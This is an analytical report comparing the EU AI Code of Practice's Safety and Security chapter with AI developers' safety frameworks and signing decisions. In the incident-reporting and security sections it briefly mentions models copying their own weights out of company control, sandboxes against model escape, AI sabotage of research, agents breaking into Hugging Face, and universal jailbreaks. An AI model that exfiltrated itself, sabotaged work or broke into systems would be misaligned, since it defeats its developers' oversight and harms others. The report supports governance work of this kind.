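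The Future of Life Institute found nothing this systematic in the company frameworks. Anthropic's framework had no specific step for finding new kinds of risk before release, although its red-teaming and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) might turn some up. Google DeepMind promised to keep looking for more risks. Meta had the most definite method, which was to hold workshops with outside experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes and how they could happen. But Meta considered only risks that were plausible, catastrophic, irreparable and "net new". The Code treats irreversibility as one consideration among several, and harm can be systemic without being catastrophic.

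### Estimating how likely and how severe

For each risk, the Code requires a signatory to gather background information, test the model, map the pathways to harm (risk modelling), and then estimate the harm's probability and severity. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all described some version of risk modelling, so Papadatos was too harsh on the largest developers in calling it "often overlooked" in company practice. Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had identified the most likely and consequential combinations of attacker, route, obstacle and harm. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed and approved its threat models. xAI worked through the steps towards biological and chemical weapons but did not combine them into scenarios.

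Outsiders could not judge the quality of this risk modelling. The institute noted that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not include the specific methods or the complete risk models. Under the Code, signatories describe their modelling results in the Model Report, so at least the AI Office can examine them.

The requirement to estimate probability and severity is a bigger departure from company policies. A capability threshold concerns whether a model can significantly help someone build a weapon. The expected harm also depends on how many people would try, how often they would succeed, and how much damage each success would do. Suppose 20 groups a year try to build a certain weapon and 1 percent succeed without the model. If the model raises the success rate to 1.5 percent even with its safeguards, the expected number of successful attempts rises from 0.2 to 0.3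 a year. Two models with the same capabilities could carry different risks if one has better safeguards or fewer malicious users.

Nobody knows the probability or severity of these harms well, and the chapter accepts estimates in words, such as "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high". A company could satisfy the measure with a label that adds little to its capability test. Still, Papadatos was right that companies usually assessed only capabilities. The closest precedents dealt with severity alone. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and xAI also used figures for expected deaths and economic damage to define a catastrophic event.

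The Code's rules for testing are closer to what Anthropic already did. Signatories must get at least as much capability out of a model as the relevant attackers could, and Anthropic's policy also required testing to account for realistic attackers' resources. The time allowed for testing differs more. The Code describes at least 20 business days, or about a month, as appropriate for most evaluations, while Anthropic wanted to both finish testing and reach a decision in about a month.

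Even detailed requirements for rigour do not make results comparable. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the research centre where one of the Code's vice-chairs works, providers still have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks. They use different methods, baselines and formats, so the AI Office cannot easily compare their findings. Evaluators have also paid less consistent attention to special access programmes, in which vetted customers may get a model version with a different risk profile.

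### Evaluators from outside the company

Before releasing a model, a signatory must have both its own staff and qualified independent outsiders evaluate it. The outsiders need expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models, and adequate security. They must not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or through its management. The chapter does not specify how much income from one developer makes an evaluator financially dependent, which matters because evaluators have few customers.

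The signatory must give the evaluators adequate time, information and computing power. Where appropriate, it must also give them access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because refusals can hide a model's capabilities.

One of the two exemptions covers a signatory that searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint anyone qualified. The signatory may proceed, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

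The other exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for the risk in question. The new model must do no better than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk. The signatory must also not foresee any materially different scenario for harm or know of any other difference that would materially raise the risk. A developer's new flagship will usually fail these conditions, so the exemption mainly helps with smaller or cheaper models.

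The choice of reference model is the weak point. A model that was on the market before the chapter was published can qualify if the signatory has good information about it and no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Anthropic could therefore use Claude Opus 4 as a reference without having sent the AI Office a Model Report on it. If a reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

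Companies used outside testers in 2025 mostly at their own discretion, and the Code takes most of that discretion away. Under Anthropic's policy, staff were to consider external evaluations "when available". The Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI promised independent evaluation "when warranted" and had used extensive outside red-teaming for GPT-5.

In one respect, Anthropic had promised more than the Code requires. Its policy called for an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether the company had followed its main procedures. Under the Code, signatories assess for themselves whether they have kept to their Frameworks, and bring in external assurance only "as appropriate".

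### Monitoring after release

People use models in ways their developers did not test. Under Measure 3.5, signatories must therefore keep gathering information about a model's capabilities, behaviour and effects after launch. They might collect user feedback, pay for reports of flaws, look for signs of misuse in software repositories and online forums, or analyse usage logs with methods that protect privacy. Signatories must also monitor the model in any products they build on it themselves.

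Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the strongest released version of a model, including its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Only models that are similarly safe or safer are exempt. The company must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators, may not train on their tests without permission, and may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings. In return, evaluators must follow basic rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. The company may delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless publishing sooner would, for example, materially increase the risk.

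This protection has no clear equivalent in the 2025 frameworks, although several of them included monitoring. For models that needed ASL-3 protection, Anthropic had to decide in advance what evidence would show that a system was operating within the accepted range of risk, and then review the system regularly. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI monitored live use of its Grok models, including on the social network X. In the institute's summary of Meta's evaluations, the last tests took place around the end of training.

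The AI Office has since encouraged companies to analyse how people use their models. It explained at a meeting of the Signatory Taskforce on 17 July 2026 that this analysis can form part of monitoring under Measure 3.5 and feed into the risk assessment, according to the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. Developers that run their models on their own servers can do this fairly easily, but those that release their weights see little of how the models are used afterwards and have to rely more on public sources.

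### Reporting serious incidents

Commitment 9 adds deadlines to the Article 55 duty to report serious incidents. They start when the signatory learns that its model was involved, directly or indirectly:

- **2 days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- **5 days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying its own weights out of the company's control;
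- **10 days** for a death;
- **15 days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights.

The Code requires a company to report an incident even if it only reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. The deadlines seem to reflect how quickly the authorities might need to act, rather than how bad the harm is. A company has twice as long to report a death as a stolen model, whose weights a thief can copy or use within hours.

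The first report covers basic facts, such as what happened, who was harmed, how the model was involved, and what the signatory is doing about it. The root cause analysis can come later. Until the incident is resolved, the signatory updates its report at least every four weeks, and it files a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Filing a report does not count as admitting wrongdoing.

Company policies contained few comparable duties to outsiders. Anthropic promised to notify a relevant US government body if a model needed stronger protection than ASL-2. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind intended to share information with governments when a model reached one of the company's critical levels, while OpenAI had no written requirement to notify anyone outside the company when a model exceeded its limit for unacceptable risk. These promises concerned a model's capabilities,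 whereas the Code's deadlines apply to harm a model may already have caused. Anthropic also promised to prepare and rehearse internal procedures for severe jailbreaks and incidents involving its model weights, but not to report such incidents to a regulator.

The Code sets no reporting deadline for near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but did not. If a model tried to copy its weights out and a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) stopped it, the signatory might not have to file an incident report. The signatory could still have to update its Model Report, which goes to the AI Office. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that OpenAI had to report its agents' break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, but that the Act may not cover future incidents.

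### Separate roles for owning and checking risk

Commitment 8 deals with a conflict of interest inside the company. The people who want to launch a model are often the ones who know most about its dangers, and they have reasons to play those dangers down. Measure 8.1 distinguishes four responsibilities:

- **Oversight** means supervising how the company manages risk, usually through a committee of the board.
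- **Ownership** means managing the risks themselves, and falls to executives who run activities such as research or products.
- **Support and monitoring** means helping the risk owners and checking their work.
- **Assurance** means telling the board, with help from internal auditors or outsiders, whether the whole arrangement is adequate.

The Code presumes that a company complies if it follows a suggested structure, but allows others. Under the suggested structure, at least one executive is in charge of support and monitoring and must not also run research, product development or any other core business that may create the risk. Smaller companies have simpler options.

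Anthropic's policy came close to the Code in some respects, since the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust saw the evidence before a release. But the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided on releases together with the chief executive, also checked whether the company followed its rules, received reports of violations and could interpret unclear passages. Reports about the officer's own conduct could go to the board. The policy required audits of the security programme and an outside review of procedures, but no auditor had the job of telling the board whether the company's risk management as a whole was good enough.

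The Future of Life Institute found wide differences among the other developers. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, company leaders made decisions, and a board committee could reverse those decisions. At Google DeepMind, internal councils handled review and approval. Meta left these to a leadership team but did not make clear who was on it. xAI assigned particular risks to named people but identified no body to oversee them. Neither Meta's nor xAI's framework mentioned internal or external audits.

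Developers' scaling policies were not the main model for Commitment 8 of the Code. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026), its three measures, on the four responsibilities, the resources for those who hold them, and a healthy risk culture, all reflect best practices from other safety-critical industries. This fits the drafting record, since the chairs took the division of responsibility from the internal-audit profession. The Commission devoted most of its analysis to Measure 8.1, where it saw the greatest need for clarification, and added a detailed checklist for companies.

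Risk culture (Measure 8.3) is the hardest of the three to check. The Code's examples of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who give information to the authorities. Anthropic already had anonymous reporting and had promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. The institute found no provisions on internal reporting or retaliation in Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks, though large companies often keep such rules in other documents.

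### Safeguards and security

Commitment 5, on safeguards against misuse and other harmful behaviour, adds the least for a company that already had something like the ASL-3 deployment standard. It requires safeguards that withstand attack and gives optional examples, such as filtering training data or opening access in stages. Anthropic's standard was more specific, with separate criteria for layered defences, red-teaming, fixing weaknesses quickly, and vetting users who get a less restricted model. The Code mainly extends the basic duty to every signatory and every model with systemic risk.

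The requirements on protecting the model itself go further. Under Measure 6.1, a signatory sets a Security Goal, which states the attackers its security measures are intended to stop. It must include insiders, "non-state external threats", and any other attackers the company expects. The chapter defines a non-state external threat as an operation by a group with:

- skills roughly comparable to those of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals;
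- several months and up to EUR 1 million to spend on this particular operation;
- substantial existing infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no existing access to the company.

ASL-3 described attackers by type instead of by budget, so the two standards don't match exactly. The main differences are these:

| Attacker | ASL-3 security standard, May 2025 | Security Goal under the Code |
|---|---|---|
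| Criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies | Covered | Covered, at least up to the defined level |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources | Not covered | Covered if the company expects them |
| States using broad, untargeted methods | Covered | Covered if the company expects them |
| States targeting the company specifically | Not covered | Covered if the company expects them |
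| Insiders without access to systems that process the weights | Covered | Covered |
| Insiders who have or can request such access | Not covered | Covered |
| The model itself | Not listed | Covered, as an insider |

The ASL-3 standard was probably strong enough to meet the Code's minimum for protection against outside criminals. A leading developer would struggle to argue that it did not expect states to target it, so it may need to protect against them too.

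The clearest conflict is over insiders, because version 2.2 no longer covered those best placed to steal model weights. According to its changelog, the standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic argued there that the danger at the CBRN-3 threshold came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model. It thought they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats a model's protections across many requests) than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. At the lower threshold for AI research, Anthropic worried mainly about AI systems sabotaging its work from the inside, which generally doesn't require theft.

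The argument is reasonable about the number of potential thieves. But one employee who stole the weights and posted them online would give everyone an unprotected model, which is the situation Anthropic was worried about at CBRN-3.

The Code defines insider threats to include senior managers, senior researchers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have joined the company, and models that copy themselves out of its systems. Under the Code's glossary, a list introduced by "including" is a minimum, so a signatory can't leave insiders out of its Security Goal. Anthropic therefore could not have used its ASL-3 scope of May 2025 unchanged as its Security Goal.

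The chapter gives a budget and skill level for the outsiders a company has to stop, but not for insiders. It does list specific protections, such as background checks on staff who might get access to unreleased weights, limits on how many people have direct access to them, and sandboxes to stop a model escaping. A company may replace these with others that achieve the same objectives. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind had committed to security levels aligned with RAND's scale without specifying measures, because the company expected the measures to change substantially.

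The Code also applies to more models. Anthropic required ASL-3 security only when it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, and the ASL-2 standard was meant to stop most opportunistic attackers. The Code requires a Security Goal for every model with systemic risk, including those that haven't reached any dangerous tier, although the company may phase in the protections as a model becomes more capable. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released under ASL-2, would have needed protection against the ten-person team if it counted as a model with systemic risk. The Code exempts a model that is less capable than at least one whose weights anyone can already download, because stealing it would gain an attacker little. As open models improve, this exemption will cover more of the older models that companies still sell.

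## Anthropic's signing and the choices of other developers

On 21 July 2025, eleven days after the Commission published the Code, Anthropic announced that it intended to sign. The Safety and Security chapter included requirements missing from Anthropic's own policy, such as a plan for harmful manipulation and protection against employees with access to model weights, but the announcement contains no objection to any provision. Anthropic's wish to keep its access to the European market, the reason given by the trade news site PPC Land, can't fully explain the decision, because a company may sell its models in the EU without signing if it shows in some other way that it complies with the Act.

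### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic wrote that the Code advances transparency, safety and accountability, which the company had long championed. It had already argued that developers should have to document how they identify, assess and mitigate risks, and it welcomed the Code as a baseline for this. Anthropic named only one of the Code's four specified risks, CBRN weapons, which its own policy covered most fully.

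Anthropic's other reasons were economic. It cited an analysis in which AI adds more than a trillion euros a year to the EU economy by the mid-2030s, and gave examples of European uses, such as drug discovery at Novo Nordisk and the European Parliament's archives. It argued that Europe could get these benefits with few harms if the public could see how companies handle safety and the companies stayed agile. It did not mention the legal advantages of signing, such as the Commission's promise to focus enforcement on adherence to the Code. These advantages probably mattered to a company that releases several models a year, though at first only for new models, because those already on the market in August 2025 have until 2027 to comply (CIO Dive, 2025).

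The Code also went further than the rules Anthropic wanted in the United States. In December 2025 Anthropic listed the core points of the federal law it had proposed earlier that year. The largest developers would have to publish a safety framework and a system card for each new model, and it would be illegal to lie about compliance or punish whistleblowers. Anthropic wanted the requirements to be "flexible" and "lightweight". Its list did not include outside evaluators, unredacted reports to a regulator or deadlines for reporting incidents, all of which it accepted by signing the Code.

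Flexibility was also the main theme of the July statement. Anthropic wrote that good policies adapt along with the technology and cited its own RSP, which it had revised several times in nearly two years. It singled out the latest revision, which had "clarified" which attackers the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. This was an awkward example because that revision excluded the best-placed insiders, whom a signatory's Security Goal must include.

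Anthropic added that the industry was still working out best practices for assessing the risks the Code covers, and that organisations like the Frontier Model Forum had "a critical role" in setting common safety practices and evaluation standards. It called the Forum a third party that connects industry and government. That description is generous because the Forum, though independent of any one developer, is an industry organisation, and Anthropic is one of its founding members.

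The role Anthropic gave the Forum matters because the Code defines best practice as the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best ones. If the Forum's members agree on a way to test for biological risk, their agreement is evidence that the method meets the definition. This arrangement is defensible, since much of the expertise in testing these models is inside the companies. But the AI Office still needs a way to tell whether a method became common because it works well or because it is cheap.

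### What "build upon" could mean

In the statement, Anthropic wrote that the Code sets its baseline through "mandatory Safety and Security Frameworks that build upon Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy". Taken literally, this is wrong, because each signatory writes its own Framework, and OpenAI says that its Framework builds on its own Preparedness Framework. Anthropic could have meant that the drafters modelled the requirement on its policy, or that its own Framework would extend that policy.

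The sentence is more naturally read as a claim about the drafters, because it describes what the Code establishes for everyone. Anthropic later made a more modest version of the same claim when it announced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026. It wrote that the principles behind companies' voluntary standards, "including those in the RSP", had helped to inform early AI policy, and gave the EU's codes as an example alongside laws in California and New York. In the same post, it said it had hoped the RSP would start a "race to the top", in which other developers adopted similar policies that went on to inform legislation. Anthropic counted this among the policy's successes, so it has an interest in seeing its influence in the Code.

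Some outsiders partly agree. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by GovAI, Williams and Freund write that Anthropic was the first company with a framework of this kind, that 11 others followed, and that these frameworks served as a foundation for regulation, including the AI Act as specified in the Code's safety chapter. They thank Markus Anderljung, one of the Code's vice-chairs, for comments, so they were in contact with at least one of the drafters, though he may not endorse the claim. But they credit the company frameworks as a group and don't trace any provision of the Code to a particular one.

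In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI also claimed credit, listing its Preparedness Framework, system cards and outside red-teamers and calling this work "instrumental" in setting industry standards and informing a workable Code. Like Anthropic, it did not name a provision that came from its work. The two companies can both be right if the drafters drew on developers' policies as a class, and the drafting record shows no more than that. Anthropic's stronger claim is that its policy came first. According to Williams and Freund, many companies modelled their frameworks on it. Much of its influence on the Code may therefore have been indirect, through the companies that copied it and the Seoul commitments.

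The July sentence uses the future tense (the Frameworks "will describe" how companies assess and mitigate risks), which suits documents that signatories still had to write. There is more direct evidence that Anthropic's own Framework grew out of its policy. In December 2025, Anthropic said that much of its Frontier Compliance Framework was "an evolution of practices we've followed for years", and traced those practices to the RSP. In February 2026, it listed the EU's codes among the requirements it addresses through public documents "including" the compliance framework. "Including" leaves room for other documents, so the text the AI Office holds may differ from the public one.

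The two documents have since diverged, and the policy now covers fewer risks than the compliance framework. In version 3.4, Anthropic writes that the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements" but was never designed to be comprehensive, and that separate documents will address any rules that exceed it or differ from it. The July sentence therefore describes well how Anthropic's compliance document began. It holds for the Code's origins only in the weaker sense that Anthropic published the first example of a format the drafters later used.

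### Signing with and without a policy

Signing requires less new work from a developer that already has a scaling policy. Anthropic had thresholds, a testing programme and people responsible for both, so it had to extend an existing system. Anthropic also benefits when its rivals sign, because they then take on duties that it had accepted voluntarily. It has used this argument for regulation elsewhere, writing that California's law stops companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models become more capable or competition intensifies. The argument is weaker for the Code because signatories may leave, but it still applies to any company that stays.

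The main risk of signing is a loss of freedom. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, arguing that one company's restraint does little when others carry on. It could do this on its own because the RSP is voluntary. If it made a comparable change to its Framework, it would have to send the AI Office the new text with an explanation, and the new text would still have to meet the Code. A detailed policy also gives the regulator something to measure the company against. A company would struggle to argue that a safeguard is impractical after publicly describing how it applied that safeguard to an earlier model.

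Signing may also extend the Commission's reach to models not offered in the EU. Reuters reported in *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (Landauro, 2026) that the Commission was discussing Anthropic's models with the company, including cybersecurity models not yet available in the EU. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that Anthropic had committed to the Code, and that this involved an obligation to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe".

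The spokesman's answer to reporters goes further than Henry Papadatos's reading, in which the Act regulates only models on the EU market, and fits poorly with the Commission's position that the Code creates no new obligations. These positions may be compatible, since a model sold only in America could still help someone attack a European power grid, and a signatory has agreed to manage its models' risks from the development stage onwards. The answer does not settle the law, but it suggests that the Commission expects signatories to discuss models they might otherwise not have mentioned, and Anthropic was discussing such models.

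A developer without a scaling policy gets more help from the Code than one that already has a policy, but it also has more work to do. If it doesn't sign, it must devise its own method of managing risk and persuade the AI Office that it is adequate. Signing gives it a structure that the regulator has already accepted, and it can start from METR's example Framework. METR based the example mainly on the Code and secondarily on elements that company policies have in common, so a developer that uses it also adopts some of the older companies' habits. The risk is that it promises tests and security measures it has never attempted, with far fewer people who know how to do them than the older companies have.

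For small companies the risk is mostly theoretical. The Safety and Security chapter applies to a signatory only once it has a model with systemic risk, so most of the smaller signatories can accept it with almost no added burden. Aleph Alpha, a German AI company that advised on the drafting, said it had signed because the Code creates legal certainty and can evolve with the technology.

An existing policy also makes it easier for a company to refuse to sign, because it can show the AI Office that policy as its alternative means of compliance. Meta is the clearest example. According to the Future of Life Institute, it issued version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework on 14 July 2025, four days after the Code came out. On 18 July, it announced that it would not sign.

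### The other large developers

The French developer Mistral was the first leading company to commit to the code, followed by OpenAI on 11 July, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Mistral's chief executive had joined the open letter against the AI Act's timetable only about a week earlier, but wanting the Act postponed is compatible with choosing the simplest way to comply with it.

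OpenAI made its signature conditional on the AI Board approving the then-current version, which protected it against late changes. Much of its announcement was about data centres, ChatGPT in Estonian schools and funds for start-ups. The company complained that regulation had too often taken "the limelight" in Europe, and asked for compliance to be as simple as possible for smaller European companies. It presented the safety commitments as reinforcing measures it had pioneered.

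Google announced its decision on 30 July and was more openly reluctant. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, the company said that the final text came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals "than where it began". The drafts had indeed become steadily looser. Google remained worried about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets. The worry about trade secrets has a clear basis in the safety chapter because of what a Model Report has to disclose. A basis for the worry about approvals is harder to find there, since a signatory doesn't need the AI Office's permission to launch a model. Google nevertheless signed without opting out of any measure, as MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported.

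Microsoft took longer to decide but criticized the Code less. On 18 July its president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that it would probably sign but needed to read the documents, and he welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry (*Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines*, The Star, 2025). On 31 July Nanna-Louise Linde, its head of European government affairs, confirmed that it would sign. CIO Dive quoted her as saying that Microsoft wanted to build trust in its models, support the European AI ecosystem and demonstrate its record of complying with EU law. She added that the AI Act "would benefit from simplification". Amazon also signed the whole Code.

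xAI split the Code. In a post reported on the same day in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), it said that it supported AI safety and would sign that chapter. It described other parts as "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions as over-reach. So xAI accepted the chapter with the heaviest duties and turned down the two that apply to every developer. Google had a similar complaint about copyright and signed anyway. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI's Risk Management Framework is dated 20 August, just under three weeks after the announcement, so the company was probably finishing its own safety policy when it made the promise.

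Meta refused outright to sign the Code. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, as saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers. Aleph Alpha had praised the Code for its legal certainty. Each has a point, because signing makes the regulator's approach more predictable, but terms such as "appropriate" safety margins leave a signatory unsure exactly what it has promised. In a post quoted by CIO Dive, Kaplan also said that the Code would "throttle" the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe. He presumably had the safety chapter in mind, at least in part, because it is the only one written specifically for frontier models.

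Meta had practical reasons to be wary of the Safety and Security chapter, though they may not have been decisive. Its framework left out risks that signatories must assess, and releasing model weights makes the required monitoring harder. But Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and xAI had all promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit, and of the eight, only Meta did not sign the chapter.

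The complaints in the signatories' statements were about copyright, trade secrets, speed and the complexity of the Act. None of the statements criticised the risk tiers or the duty to write a Framework, as one would expect if the signatories were already familiar with the central parts of the safety chapter.

### Changes to the list of signatories

The large developers have kept to these choices. The European Commission listed 28 signatories of the whole Code in April 2026 and 21 by September 2026. Eight small organisations, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, had left the list, and AI Studio Delta had joined. The Commission does not explain the removals on its page. The organisations may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed those with no general-purpose model of their own. The changes make little difference to the safety chapter, because no large developer joined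 or left. Meta is still absent, as are the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai.

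## The dispute over whether industry practice set the bar

The developers that signed made no public complaint about the risk tiers or the Framework. Either the Safety and Security chapter required little of them, or it required things they already thought sensible. The dispute over which is true has been muddled because "industry set the bar" can mean that companies supplied the form of the rules, that whatever companies currently do counts as the minimum, or that companies decide how much risk everyone else has to live with. One of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a regulator could adopt a company's format but set limits the company would oppose.

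### Where the form came from

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) makes the claim about form most bluntly. It says that the Framework and the Model Report "effectively formalise existing industry practices" and names the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that campaigns for trustworthy AI, took part in drafting the Code. The analysis gives no provision-by-provision evidence, but Anthropic and OpenAI have claimed much the same credit. In a press release quoted by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen similarly called the Code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs".

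*The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025) traces the chapter's cycle of identifying, analysing, judging and reducing risks to general risk management. Siméon Campos founded SaferAI, which rates companies' safety frameworks and helped one company write its own. He notes that the chemical, aviation and nuclear industries all arrived at roughly the same cycle despite having very different hazards. He finds that the chapter departs most from AI companies' habits in its rules on internal responsibility, which resemble those in finance and aviation. He spends little time on the tiers because he sees "nothing new under the sun" in them except the requirement that they be measurable.

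The companies' influence is therefore strongest in the part of the chapter that determines whether a model can be released. Capability tiers suit companies that already test their models. The tiers describe what a model can do, but they don't specify how much harm the public should tolerate unless someone adds a limit.

### What counts as good enough

The chapter's minimum standard depends on three terms that Samwald and colleagues define in its glossary:

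- **Best practice** means the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the ones that best assess and mitigate those risks at a given time.
- **State of the art** means the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, which "goes beyond best practice".
- **Appropriate** means suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A signatory can meet this standard through best practice, through the state of the art, or through something more innovative still.

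The definition of best practice gives critics good reason to worry. No regulator or independent researcher has to agree that a method is any good. The glossary doesn't settle how many providers must accept it, and the group includes providers that refused to sign the Code. If best practice were the standard throughout the chapter, the industry would be setting its own minimum. The chapter asks for more in some places than in others:

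| What a signatory does | Standard |
|---|---|
| Writes and updates its Framework | State of the art |
| Tests the model and draws out what it can do | At least state of the art |
| Models the routes to harm and estimates the risk | At least state of the art |
| Tests whether its safety mitigations work | At least state of the art |
| Defines risk tiers and a safety margin | Appropriate |
| Puts safety mitigations in place | Appropriate, including robust enough under attack |
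| Protects the model from theft | Appropriate to its own Security Goal |
| Monitors the model after release | Appropriate |

A signatory must use the most advanced methods to find out how dangerous its model is, but it may respond with safeguards that its competitors also consider good enough. This difference can be defended on the grounds that better measurement helps everyone, while the strongest conceivable safeguards would be wasteful for a model that poses little danger. However, measurement doesn't protect anyone unless the signatory also acts on the results.

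Two passages narrow the gap. An "appropriate" measure must suit its purpose, so a filter that any competent attacker can defeat is not appropriate, even if every provider uses it. The chapter's first recital adds that appropriate measures will "often" have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. No developer of a leading model can conclusively rule out misuse for biological weapons, so the recital points towards state-of-the-art safeguards where they matter most. A company can still argue that its case is an exception, or that a costly safeguard would be suitable but not "necessary".

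Read literally, the definition of "state of the art" means that once every provider accepts a testing method, it becomes best practice, and signatories need to go beyond it if research has produced anything further. Universities and government institutes do some of that research, so the companies don't fully control the standard. But the definition doesn't specify who decides where the forefront of research is. Campos expects the AI Office to update the meaning "every now and then", and the text supports him, since signatories agree to interpret the chapter in accordance with the AI Office's guidance.

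Until the AI Office gives such guidance on a method, the signatory makes the initial choice of practice. It must record its reasons and show them to the AI Office on request. Under another recital, a company deserves recognition for advancing the state of the art if it can demonstrate equal or better safety by more efficient means. This rewards useful engineering, but it also gives companies a respectable way to present cost savings as progress, so the AI Office would need to check the demonstration carefully.

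### Older and open models as yardsticks

In two places the chapter adjusts its demands to models that already exist. Here the market comes closest to setting the minimum directly.

Under Appendix 2, a signatory can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model", for instance by skipping the outside evaluators. If the reference model was released after the chapter was published, it must have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have its Model Report. Older reference models don't have to meet either requirement. The signatory must also know the reference model well. The chapter assumes a signatory knows its own models well, and that it knows another company's model well if it has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.

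Campos defends the idea with the example of a company that trains a large, a medium and a small model together. Campos argues that if the company can show that the largest is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, most of the effort should go into the largest.

ALLAI objects that models with similar architectures can pose different risks depending on how, where and by whom they are used. The text mostly answers this objection, because the comparison covers a model's design, its scores, the tools it can use and the ways harm could happen, and any uncertainty must widen the safety margin. A model with the same scores but new access to laboratory equipment would probably fail the comparison.

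The special treatment of models released before 10 July 2025 is harder to defend. Their developers may have had weak safety policies or none, and a signatory needs only to have no reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable. For these models, past industry practice does set the minimum. The effect fades as new models become more capable than the old ones, and by late 2026 few developers could plausibly compare a flagship model with anything from early 2025.

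The route through a Model Report will matter for longer, because a model that qualified by comparison can become the reference for the next one. The chapter allows minor gains in capability at each step if they don't materially increase the risk. After ten models, each 2 percent better than the last on some benchmark, the tenth would be 22 percent better than the original reference model. No rule requires the signatory to compare those two, though a careful regulator would ask for that.

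The other yardstick is the strongest model that anyone can download. Commitment 6 exempts less capable models from the security requirements. That model's developer, whether or not it signed the Code, can therefore lower the security minimum for everyone with a weaker model, even if the release was reckless.

The wording also compares "capabilities" in general, whereas Appendix 2 compares them risk by risk. This leaves it unclear whether a model that is worse than an open model at most things but better at virology is exempt. Given the chapter's purpose, it should not be.

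### How far the chapter goes beyond company practice

CSET wrote that the chapter's minimum standard "goes far beyond current industry practices". Henry Papadatos made a similar judgment in AI Frontiers, but he thanked Campos for comments on the article, so their opinions are not independent. Campos explained the gap by saying that companies had been "cherry picking" practices and that no company was ahead of the others on every point. The duties that the Code added to company policies, such as the fixed list of four risks and the deadlines for incident reports, support their view.

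*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* graded twelve companies against detailed criteria. The best company scored 22 percent on setting a risk tolerance, which means stating how much risk is too much, and several scored 3 percent. The best score for turning a tolerance into working thresholds and safeguards was 34 percent. Every company scored zero for expressing its tolerance fully in numbers, as a probability multiplied by a severity. The grades depend on the researchers' idea of a good framework, and companies may have better documents that they have not published. Still, if the drafters had copied average practice, the chapter would contain hardly any limits on risk.

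The same scores weaken the claim that the chapter goes far beyond industry practice, because the chapter does not require the practice on which every company scored zero. A signatory could estimate risks in words, define its tiers by what a model can do, and comply fully with the Code while still scoring zero on that practice.

In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs called their work "the best framework of its kind in the world", while acknowledging difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. The human rights organisation WITNESS, in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), welcomed the final text as more balanced than the drafts, but complained that private-sector interests had come before civil society's requests on fundamental rights.

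Civil society did win some changes. 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from participants in the drafting, protested that the third draft had made it voluntary to consider risks to fundamental rights and risks from child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. The final text requires signatories to draw on a list of examples that includes all three when they look for systemic risks, though they can still conclude that none of the three is systemic for their model. ALLAI counted the change among the Code's strengths.

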